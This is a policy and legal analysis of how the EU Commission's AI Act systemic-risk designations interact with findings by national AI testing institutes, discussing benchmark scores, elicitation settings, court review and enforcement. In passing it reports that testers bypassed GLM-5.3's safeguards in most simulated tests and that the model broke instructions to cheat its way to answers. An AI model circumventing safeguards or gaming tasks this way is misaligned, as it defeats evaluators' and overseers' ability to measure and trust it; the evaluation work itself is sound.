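The Commission applies the Act's legal test of systemic risk. The answer is yes or no, and a yes brings legal duties.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. It concentrates on capabilities that matter for national security, such as hacking, and doesn't put models into legal categories. The recent assessments of individual models on NIST's publications list are all about Chinese models, with American ones for comparison. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST. The EU's definition of systemic risk doesn't depend on a model's nationality, so the Commission could accept CAISI's measurements without accepting Lutnick's conclusion.

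CAISI, which tested the Chinese models, has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISSI officials will answer to two White House officials. This could affect which models CAISSI tests and which results it publishes, though it doesn't make its measurements wrong.

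Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models from several countries. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) say its mandate overlaps with the AI Office's and suggest that the two develop standards together. UK AISI could offer a useful third opinion on American and Chinese models because it is neither their home-country institute nor the regulator.

China has no single institute whose results count as official. Members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do their own research. In 2025 the laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models that sorted their risks into green, yellow and red zones, with none in red. The laboratory defined the zones itself, so a model in its yellow zone could still meet the EU's definition of systemic risk.

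CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how two bodies could agree on a model's capabilities but reach different results. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), had overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, and concluded that GLM-5.2 lagged behind the American frontier. The Commission would agree if it compared GLM-5.2 with the best models at the time. But if it used a reference model chosen in January 2026, perhaps GPT-5.2 itself, it could find that GLM-5.2 has high-impact capabilities.

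The two bodies may also assess different risks. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has no tests for loss of control or harmful manipulation, two of the four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must consider. Its biology test measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The report therefore gives the Commission much better evidence about cyberattacks than about biological weapons.

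### CAISI's results for DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed but about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

CAISI combines the results of many tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how difficult they are. On CAISI's scale, 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model that solves a certain task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time with 400 more points. CAISI then compares the model's overall score with those of earlier American models.

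The overall score conceals large differences between subjects. The table gives some of the percentages from the July report.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024: advanced school mathematics | 96.4 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real software | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
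| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scores little more than half as high on PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI created. An assessor could reasonably call the two models equivalent based on mathematics and science, but not based on PortBench and hacking. Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider benchmarks but doesn't specify which ones.

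The newest published results for a Kimi model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and asked it to write code that exploits them. The test, ExploitBench, gives partial credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code. The best models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

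The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly below the frontier but could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it had initial access. The second conclusion would worry a European hospital with such a network more, but the first matters more for classification because the Act requires capabilities equal to those of the most advanced models.

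Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is a stronger candidate for designation. On 17 September, CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the rival developer Anthropic. The House Homeland Security Committee cites the finding in a report on American companies' dependence on Chinese models, whereas the Commission could use it as evidence for a designation.

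The main Chinese figures for GLM-5.3 come from Zhipu itself. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), the company worked with two universities and several security firms, and the model found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. This count doesn't show whether another model would have found as many. It is unclear whether any Chinese state-backed body has published its own tests of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro.

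### One test, several scores

Japan's AI Safety Institute also ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, and its first result was badly wrong. The model scored 3.8%, lower than its predecessor, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). When the institute read the records, it found that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted its code for scoring.

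The institute then changed three settings in the software that passes tasks and tool results to the model. These settings controlled whether the software sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it, whether it kept that reasoning in the text the model works from, and whether it explicitly switched on the reasoning mode. With the new settings, GLM-5.3 scored 52.1%. The institute doesn't know which change made the difference.

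| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | Not retested |
| CAISI, July 2026 | 21.4% | – | 38.1% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | 24% | – | – |
| Zhipu | – | 54.4% | – |
| CAISI, September 2026 | – | About 61% | – |

GLM-5.3 scored far below Claude Opus 4.8 with the first settings and far above it with the corrected ones. If the Commission used Opus 4.8 as its reference model, those three settings could determine whether it found that GLM-5.3 had high-impact capabilities. The smaller differences probably aren't all due to chance either, since CAISI gives an error of only 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.2's score of 21.4%.

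Test results depend partly on elicitation, which means finding the settings that suit a model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a simple prompt that Zhipu recommends. A home-country institute that works closely with the developer may know such details when the AI Office does not.

### Versions, safeguards and scoring

Two institutes may test slightly different models under the same name. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers instead of using Zhipu's API, and it warns that tests through the API may give different results. It chose a compressed version because Zhipu seems to serve that version to customers, and it checked its setup by reproducing two of the company's published results. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, and the way the model was hosted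 allowed them to run only some of their tests.

Safeguards cause larger differences. CAISI tested the American models' capabilities with the filters around them switched off, though the models kept the refusals they had learned in training. Its scores therefore describe versions that the public cannot use. An institute that tested the public versions might accurately report that they refuse most dangerous requests. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to avoid classification, so it would give more weight to CAISI's figures.

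The difference is smaller for Chinese open-weight models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. These techniques did not work on Claude models with safeguards.

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. Kimi K3 scores 32% on ExploitBench with partial credit, but 0% if only arbitrary code execution counts. The decision is harder when a model cheats. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke instructions. If a model gets the answer to a hacking puzzle from a website, one tester might count the task as solved and another might discard the result. Discarding it makes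 more sense when testers want to know whether the model could attack a system for which nobody has published a solution.

Even if the Commission and a home-country institute agree that a model has a capability, they may disagree about whether it proves a risk. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of ExploitBench on 8 of 41 tasks in the Japanese test. But the test uses V8 alone, without the other protections in a real browser, and the model may have seen published solutions to the tasks during training. One body could treat the eight successes as a warning, while the other could reasonably want to see an attack on a complete browser first.

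### The number of attempts

Part of the gap between CAISI's 61% and the Japanese institute's 52.1% probably comes from the number of attempts. The Japanese institute gave GLM-5.3 one attempt at each task, while CAISI gave it three and kept the best. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu's page about the model, the company combined the capabilities the model reached on each task across three revisions. If a model gets four points in one round and four different points in another, it scores four when only the best round counts and eight when the rounds are combined. Zhipu still reported a lower score than CAISI, so other parts of the setup must matter too.

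An institute and the AI Office can reach different conclusions about the same model just because they allow it different numbers of attempts. This can happen even if both test it on the same 100 hacking tasks and consider it dangerous if it solves at least 20% of them.

The institute allows one attempt per task, and the model solves 12 of the 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 20%. The institute reports that the model is below the threshold, though a true rate at the top of that range would be only just below it.

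The AI Office allows five attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds. If each attempt has a 12% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.12)^5 ≈ 0.47

The model now solves about 47% of the tasks, well above the threshold. Even if its true single-attempt rate were only 7%, it would solve about 30% of them in five attempts.

Extra attempts raise a score less when tasks differ in difficulty, as real tasks do. If a model always solves the same 12 of 100 tasks and never solves the others, it scores 12% however often it tries. If it has a 40% chance on each of 30 tasks and no chance on the other 70, it averages 12% with one attempt but about 28% with five. The AI Office should therefore check the results for each task before it converts one institute's score into another's.

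Whether a test should allow one attempt or several depends on the danger being assessed. An attacker who can test code privately can try again after every failure. The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 cost about $17 per task, so five attempts would cost roughly $83. But an attacker inside a company's network may set off an alarm with the first mistake. The simulated network in the Kimi K3 tests had no penalty for setting off alarms, so results from repeated attempts may overstate the danger to a well-defended company.

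Testers who make only a few attempts can also miss an ability that a model shows rarely. If Kimi K3 has a 10% chance of completing the network attack on each attempt, a tester who runs it once would miss the ability 90% of the time, and one who runs it ten times would still miss it about a third of the time.

### Joint tests by the network of institutes

The AI Office belongs to an international network of government testing bodies, which has run joint exercises partly to reduce such differences in results. In the first, in November 2024, institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method and in how they had optimised the model could affect the results. The second, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The EU took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international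 testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third exercise, in July 2025, was led by Britain, Singapore and Japan and tested AI agents in areas including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), so it has some experience of running the same tests as other institutes.

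The third exercise was meant to improve testing methods, not to decide whether a model was dangerous. UK AISI's list of participants doesn't include the United States or China, so the exercise is weak evidence about whether the AI Office would get the same results as an American or Chinese institute. The network has since made measurement its main purpose. At a December meeting in San Diego, its members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

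Institutes can agree closely when they measure similar things. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, and CAISI found the same for the model's cyber capabilities. On longer simulated attacks, UK AISI judged its performance closer to that of the older Opus 4.5. UK AISI therefore put the model four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the kind of task.

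### No conflict on record

The Commission has published no findings about a model, so there appears to be no public case in which it has contradicted a home-country institute. The two could have disagreed in private, since CAISI also tests American models and does not have to publish what it finds.

CAISI's recent public assessments cover Chinese models, so its results are more likely to support the designation of a Chinese model than to contradict the designation of an American one. A Chinese developer that wanted to contest a designation would probably have to rely on its own tests or those of a Chinese institute.

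Outsiders can tell whether two results really conflict only if both bodies publish their methods. The European Commission's January workshop on embedded evaluations is due to discuss what evaluators may publish about their methods and about any access a company refused.

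## Which finding counts in the EU when the two conflict

Inside the EU, the Commission's decision counts. It binds the developer from the day they receive it and stays valid until the Commission withdraws it or an EU court annuls it. A contrary finding by an institute in the developer's home country is only evidence. The Commission has to consider that finding if it is relevant and the developer submits it, but may reject it if the Commission gives reasons.

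### No rule of deference

The Act gives a foreign institute's finding about a general-purpose model no legal effect. In the version of Article 52 on the European Commission's website, only the provider, the Commission and the scientific panel help decide a model's status. Lawmakers did consider foreign testing in Article 39, which allows testing bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU to certify high-risk AI systems. The chapter on general-purpose models has no such rule, so it would be hard to argue that one is implied.

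Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if a confidentiality arrangement is in place. The Commission could learn of a foreign finding this way, but it wouldn't have to follow it. It is also doubtful whether the American institute CAISSI, formerly CAISI, counts as a regulator.

The Code of Practice doesn't give foreign institutes' findings priority either. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to take account of information from the AI Office and the scientific panel when they list a model's possible risks. They must also take account of information from bodies such as the international network of institutes, but only if the Office has endorsed those bodies for this purpose.

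A home-country institute could probably serve as one of a company's outside evaluators, because the Code requires evaluators to be independent of the company but not of governments. Its report would then go to the AI Office with the company's own, as far as confidentiality allows. A good result wouldn't replace the company's risk assessment. The Code allows less testing for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model", but a foreign institute's approval is not enough to make a model a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the Code's own assessment process.

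### Agreements with other governments

No known agreement with the United States, Britain or China changes this. In April 2024, the AI Office and CAISI's predecessor agreed to hold a dialogue about their work, but they did not agree to accept each other's results. The EU and China have discussed AI in a high-level digital dialogue, also without such an agreement.

Britain may come closest, since it and the EU plan to launch a digital partnership in 2027 that could cover AI safety, according to *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026). The details are unsettled. Their joint statement refers to "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", so neither side is likely to let the other decide which models are dangerous.

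A wider agreement is still some way off. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, but Uuk reports that the US government opposes international regulation. Uuk also reports that in November the EU was still raising the matter in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A new international body would settle conflicts between findings only if its members agreed to be bound by its results.

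### Where a developer can use a favourable finding

A developer has several opportunities to put a home-country finding before EU officials or judges.

| Stage | Time limit | Do the duties apply in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments against classification by compute | With the notification, which is due within two weeks | Yes |
| Hearing before a designation under Article 52(4) | Set by the Commission, with no fixed minimum | No, they start with the decision |
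| Reply to preliminary findings in a case that may lead to a fine | Set by the Commission, at least 21 days | Yes |
| Request to reassess a designation under Article 52(4) | No earlier than six months after the decision | Yes |
| Action for annulment at the General Court | Two months and ten days after the developer receives the decision | Yes, unless the court suspends the decision |

A home-country finding will rarely be ready in time for the notification, which may be due before training ends. The developer could submit the institute's results for its previous model and explain why it expects the new one to be similar, but this is much weaker evidence than a finding on the new model.

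Developers have 21 days to reply to preliminary findings, and the European Commission's July 2026 regulation limits the reply to 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. A report in Chinese needs a faithful translation into an official EU language. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, but the developer can request an extension before the deadline.

The developer may also want its home institute to check the Commission's evidence. This would be difficult because the developer may use documents from the Commission's file only for the case itself and related proceedings under the Act. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file, and they must be firms or work for firms, which probably excludes a government institute.

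A developer has to decide whether to challenge a designation in court before it knows whether the Commission would reverse the designation on reassessment. A developer that receives a designation on 15 January, for example, has until 25 March to go to court but can't request a reassessment until the middle of July.

If the home institute publishes a favourable report in May, the deadline for going to court has passed. The report might not have helped in court anyway, because EU judges assess a decision on the facts and information available when the Commission made it. The developer would have to use the report in a reassessment request and show that it contains new reasons. If the Commission refused, the developer could perhaps challenge the refusal, but the courts do not let a company restart an expired deadline by getting the Commission to confirm an old decision on the same facts.

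A model that has systemic-risk status because of its training compute gets that status without a Commission decision, so its developer has no decision to ask a court to annul. The developer first has to argue to the Commission that the model is an exception, and can go to court if the Commission rejects the argument.

### Suspending a decision

Challenging the Commission's decision in court doesn't suspend it. The court can suspend the decision if the developer has an arguable case and would otherwise suffer serious harm that a later victory could not repair. The judges also weigh this harm against the public interest. They usually regard financial losses as reparable, so the cost of extra safety tests would rarely justify a suspension.

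Two cases under other EU technology laws show how difficult this is. In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a "gatekeeper" under the EU's competition law for large digital platforms. ByteDance asked the General Court to suspend the designation, but the court refused in February 2024 and dismissed the whole case that July. In a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a judge suspended Amazon's duty to publish a database of advertisements. The Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024, ruling that the public interest outweighed the likely harm to Amazon.

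A developer would probably have a better chance of getting a court to suspend a demand for its model's weights, because if the weights leaked from the Commission's computers, no later judgment could make them secret again.

### How closely the courts review technical judgements

When EU judges review a technical decision, they check whether the Commission followed a fair procedure, got its facts right and drew conclusions the evidence can support.

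*Technische Universität München* (C-269/90), decided by the Court of Justice in 1991, is the case most similar to a dispute about a model's capabilities. A university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying customs duty. The exemption applied only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument, and the Commission decided that one did.

The Court accepted that the Commission had discretion on such technical questions, but said this made fair procedure even more important. The Commission must examine all relevant aspects carefully and impartially, let the person concerned put their case, and give adequate reasons. The Court declared the decision invalid because the Commission's expert group did not have the necessary scientific knowledge, the university had no chance to explain its position, and the reasons were inadequate. A developer could make the same objections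 if, for example, the Commission relied on cybersecurity experts to compare models' knowledge of biology.

In *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99), from 2002, the General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld an EU ban on using the antibiotic virginiamycin to make farm animals grow faster. EU lawmakers feared that this use would make bacteria resistant to human medicines, although the EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to public health. The court held that EU institutions may act before a risk is certain, but not on a purely hypothetical one. It also held that they may depart from expert advice if their reasons are at least as scientifically rigorous as that advice.

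The advice in *Pfizer* came from a committee set up under EU law. A foreign institute has no such status, so the Commission could probably reject its findings with a somewhat shorter explanation. A developer might also have to wait years for a ruling, as the court in *Pfizer* refused to suspend the ban and took more than three years to decide the case.

In 2005, *Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P) set a more demanding standard for evidence. The Commission had prohibited a merger between the packaging group Tetra Laval and Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment of that prohibition. It held that judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and that it can support the Commission's conclusion.

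Suppose the Commission finds that a model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks, while the home institute reports 20%. If the Commission discovers from the institute's test records that the testers left the model's reasoning mode off, and explains this in its decision, a court would very probably let the designation stand. If the decision didn't mention the institute's report, the court could annul the designation without ruling on which score was right. The Commission could then correct the omission and designate the model again.

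This limited review applies only to technical judgements. The judges decide for themselves what the law means, so a developer may do better by arguing that the Commission misunderstood the term "high-impact capabilities" than by disputing a test score. The judges can also cancel a fine or change its amount.

### The precedent of General Electric and Honeywell

The EU has already prohibited a merger that American authorities had approved. In 2000 General Electric, which made aircraft engines, agreed to buy Honeywell, which made aircraft electronics and smaller engines, for more than $40 billion. The US Justice Department cleared the merger in May 2001 on limited conditions. The Commission prohibited it that July, partly because it feared that the merged company would sell engines and electronics as a package that competitors could not match.

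In December 2005, the General Court found serious errors in the Commission's reasoning about packages. It still upheld the prohibition because the merger would have harmed competition in three smaller markets: engines for large regional jets, engines for corporate jets, and small marine gas turbines. The companies had given up the merger four years earlier.

The court also said that a company may use a foreign authority's reasoning as an argument, but that this reasoning can't be conclusive, because the evidence and the law may differ. Developers who rely on an institute's report will probably get the same answer.

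The comparison is weaker in other respects. General Electric and Honeywell could not merge in America and remain separate in Europe, so the stricter authority effectively decided for the whole world, whereas a designated model can stay on sale in both places. The Justice Department was also enforcing American competition law, while CAISI does not approve or prohibit models.

Errors in the Commission's reasoning might matter more when it designates a model than they did in the merger case. Harm to competition in any one of the three markets was enough to support the merger decision, whereas designation requires an overall assessment of the criteria in Annex XIII. A serious error about hacking could therefore undermine the whole decision, even if the Commission was right about the number of users. The Commission can reduce this danger by explaining which findings would be sufficient on their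 own.

The merger case also suggests that cooperation alone will not prevent conflicts. American and EU competition authorities reached opposite decisions despite a cooperation agreement dating from 1991. The AI Office and CAISI have no comparable agreement.

### Whether a developer can obey both sides

If CAISI finds that an American model poses little risk but the Commission designates it, the developer must carry out the Article 55 duties in the EU. It can obey both governments, because CAISI's finding doesn't require it to do anything in the US. American tests of models' hacking abilities are voluntary, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) reports that the September agreement between the White House and AI companies leaves the companies to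 police themselves. President Trump's AI task force has said that developers must report security incidents, but a company can report the same incident to both governments.

A developer faces conflicting legal obligations if its home government forbids something that the Commission demands. China's Data Security Law, for example, prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official permission. If Chinese authorities applied it to a Commission request for training records and refused permission, the developer could not comply with both the law and the request. That conflict would come from the Data Security Law and would exist whatever a Chinese institute had found about the model.

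The home government may also be the stricter one. In June 2026, US authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models over national security concerns, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. The Commission is not known to have taken a different view of those models. If it had found that they posed no systemic risk, Anthropic would have been free of the AI Act's Article 55 duties for them but would still have had to follow the American order. Following that order would not have broken the Act, which doesn't require a company to offer its models in Europe.

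A milder finding by the Commission might not last long in such a case, because the Commission can designate a model as soon as it has good evidence, including evidence from the home institute. Only the developer has to wait six months before requesting a reassessment. If the model already has systemic-risk status and its developer has signed the Code, the developer may also have to update its report to the AI Office, because the home finding could show that the developer's risk assessment was wrong.

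In a third case, the two bodies agree on the data but judge it by different criteria. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks and the world's best model completes 62%, with a margin of error of three percentage points. The home institute assesses whether the model could break into well-defended government networks. It thinks this would take a score of 80%, so it reports a low risk. The Commission assesses whether the model matches the most advanced ones and finds that it does.

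The developer has to carry out the EU duties and whatever its own government requires, and it can do both. It would gain little by sending the institute's conclusion to the Commission, because the Commission does not dispute the score. It could instead argue that a model has to match the leaders in more than hacking to have high-impact capabilities. The court would decide that question of law for itself.

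A developer is more likely to face conflicting legal duties when its home government's finding is secret. The Code lets a company redact its report to the AI Office for national-security reasons, but Article 91 has no express exception of this kind for formal requests for information, and the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer. If the Commission asks for all government test results and the home government has classified one of them, the developer may be unable to obey both.

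If the law of its home country allows, the developer should tell the Commission that it is withholding information. It could also ask its government to release a summary, or give the Commission enough access to the model to run a similar test. Until then, a favourable secret finding does not help the developer, because the Commission can't weigh evidence it has not seen.

The institute might instead send an unfavourable secret finding directly to the European Commission. Under the Commission's rules for cases that may lead to a fine, anyone who volunteers a document agrees that the accused company may get access to it. The Commission can let only the company's outside lawyers and experts see the document and, in exceptional cases, withhold it even from them. An institute that works with intelligence agencies may still decide not to share its finding.

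The Commission would also risk losing in court if it relied on a finding without having the evidence behind it. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled for Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because a United Nations committee had listed him as linked to terrorism. EU officials had the committee's summary of its reasons but could not produce evidence for them. If the Commission had only a classified summary from a home-country institute, it would have much the same problem producing evidence in court.

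### Should the EU defer to home-country institutes?

The best practical argument for deference is that some institutes see models earlier than the AI Office does and know them better. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. The AI Office usually gets a company's full report only around the time of release. Repeating another institute's tests also takes time that the AI Office's small staff could spend on risks nobody has examined, and it may give more people access to a dangerous model.

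However, this early access depends on companies' goodwill, because the British institute cannot compel them to share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. The US government had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release. It has since reversed that request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Commission can demand access by law and fine a company that refuses. If the Commission deferred to an institute without such powers, a developer could influence the result by deciding what the institute was allowed to test.

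A home-country institute may also have a conflict of interest. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI companies to succeed. By November it had no leader and was being drawn closer to the White House, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026). The possible conflict is a good reason not to let CAISI decide whether an American company has duties in Europe. A Chinese state-backed institute would raise the same concern about Chinese models, and the EU would have trouble explaining why it deferred to one government but not the other.

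An American developer could fairly object that the Commission isn't neutral either, since it wants to build up Europe's own AI industry. But the developer can challenge the Commission's decision in court, whereas people in Europe have no obvious way to challenge a decision by CAISI not to test for a risk that affects them.

The two bodies also protect different people. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, for example, had no tests for harmful manipulation. An American institute has little reason to find out whether a model can mislead voters in Slovak, or how it would affect a hospital network in Portugal. The EU would still have to assess these risks itself, so deference would save less effort than its supporters hope.

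More limited recognition would avoid most of these problems. Under an agreement revised in 2017, EU and American medicines regulators rely on each other's inspections of many drug factories, but each still decides which medicines to approve. The Commission could likewise accept CAISI's score on a hacking test if CAISI disclosed its settings, the number of attempts and the records of each run. The AI Office could rerun a small sample of the test to check the score, and the Commission would still decide whether the model poses systemic risk.

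## What the Commission can order, and how far it works abroad

The Commission's finding has legal force in the EU, but the developer may keep its staff, servers and money in California or Hangzhou. The Commission's powers work best against a company that wants to keep selling access to its model in Europe, and are much weaker against one that has published its model's weights and earns nothing there. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has ordered a measure under Article 93 or fined the developer of a general-purpose model.

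### Dialogue and commitments

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission orders anything, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. This is a formal stage, unlike the technical compliance dialogues the Office already holds with companies. The Office may skip this stage, for instance if a company has ignored earlier letters.

The provider of a model with systemic-risk status can use the dialogue to offer commitments that would reduce a risk. The Commission can make these binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a company might offer to let outside evaluators test every new version for hacking abilities a month before release. The company would avoid an order it had no part in writing, and the Commission would get a remedy without a long dispute over whether the company had broken the law.

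If the company breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen a closed case. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine the company for the breach alone. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure "requested under Article 93", and the company offered its commitments without any such request. After the first breach, the Commission could formally request the same measures, so that it could fine the company for ignoring them.

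### Orders under Article 93

The Commission can require a provider to do three kinds of thing, where "necessary and appropriate":

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the training summary and the authorised representative;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

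Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply, so these requests are orders in practice.

The first kind does not cover the duties in Article 55 on testing, risk, incidents and security. The Commission can simply order a company without a copyright policy to write one. It can fine a company for protecting its model's weights badly, but to order better protection it apparently has to evaluate the model first or get the company to commit to the improvement. This difference is odd, though lawmakers may have wanted evidence before officials started redesigning a company's safety measures.

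The Act does not define "serious and substantiated concern". "Concern" suggests that the Commission does not have to prove that harm will happen. "Substantiated" presumably means that others must be able to check the evidence. A single alarming transcript would probably not be enough, but a series of recorded tests in which evaluators repeatedly got past a model's filters and had it break into realistic networks probably would.

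The concern must also come from an evaluation under Article 92. If CAISI found that a Chinese model was dangerous, the Commission could treat that finding as a reason to test the model, but it would have to run its own evaluation before ordering the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission does not appear to have formally evaluated any model, so it probably could not lawfully issue such an order today.

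Existing safeguards should matter more when the Commission decides whether to order new ones than when it classifies a model. The Commission won't accept a model's refusals as a reason to keep it out of the systemic-risk category, but a decision to order more safeguards depends on how well the existing ones work. A home-country institute that had spent weeks trying to break a model's filters would therefore have useful evidence, even if the Commission had rejected its view of how the model should be classified.

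Article 93 sets no separate condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. But EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would have to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. It could restrict one feature, such as a model's ability to run code on other machines, and leave the rest of the model on the market.

### Interim measures

An evaluation can take months. In its July 2026 regulation on proceedings, which took effect on 10 August, the European Commission gave itself the power to act faster in urgent cases. Before opening proceedings, it can order interim measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if it finds a breach of the Act on a first look at the evidence and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

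The Commission's power to order interim measures is limited because it requires a breach, unlike its power to order risk reduction under Article 93. To order an interim measure against a company that has followed every rule but whose model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to argue that the danger itself shows a failure to mitigate risks under Article 55.

A developer could also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The Act lets the Commission lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations and for cases that may lead to a fine, but it does not mention such measures against developers of general-purpose models. The developer could argue that only Parliament and the Council can create a power to stop sales. The Commission would reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only lets it do so earlier. Article 101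 also does not mention fines for ignoring an interim measure, so the Commission would probably have to fine the company for the underlying breach.

The nearest comparison, from EU competition law, gives little reason to expect the Commission to act quickly. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp's service for businesses. According to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, the Commission opened proceedings in December, notified Meta of possible interim measures in February 2026 and was still sending it further objections on 15 April, six months after the change. The AI Act procedure has fewer formal steps, but it also gives the developer a right to be heard, though perhaps only briefly.

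### The maximum fine

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives incorrect or incomplete information, ignores an Article 93 measure or refuses access for an evaluation. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that a company can therefore be fined for refusing to answer a request even if its model is perfectly safe.

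The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and the fixed sum sets it for the rest. The companies in the table are invented.

| Developer | Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large American developer | €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | 3% |
| Mid-sized developer | €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
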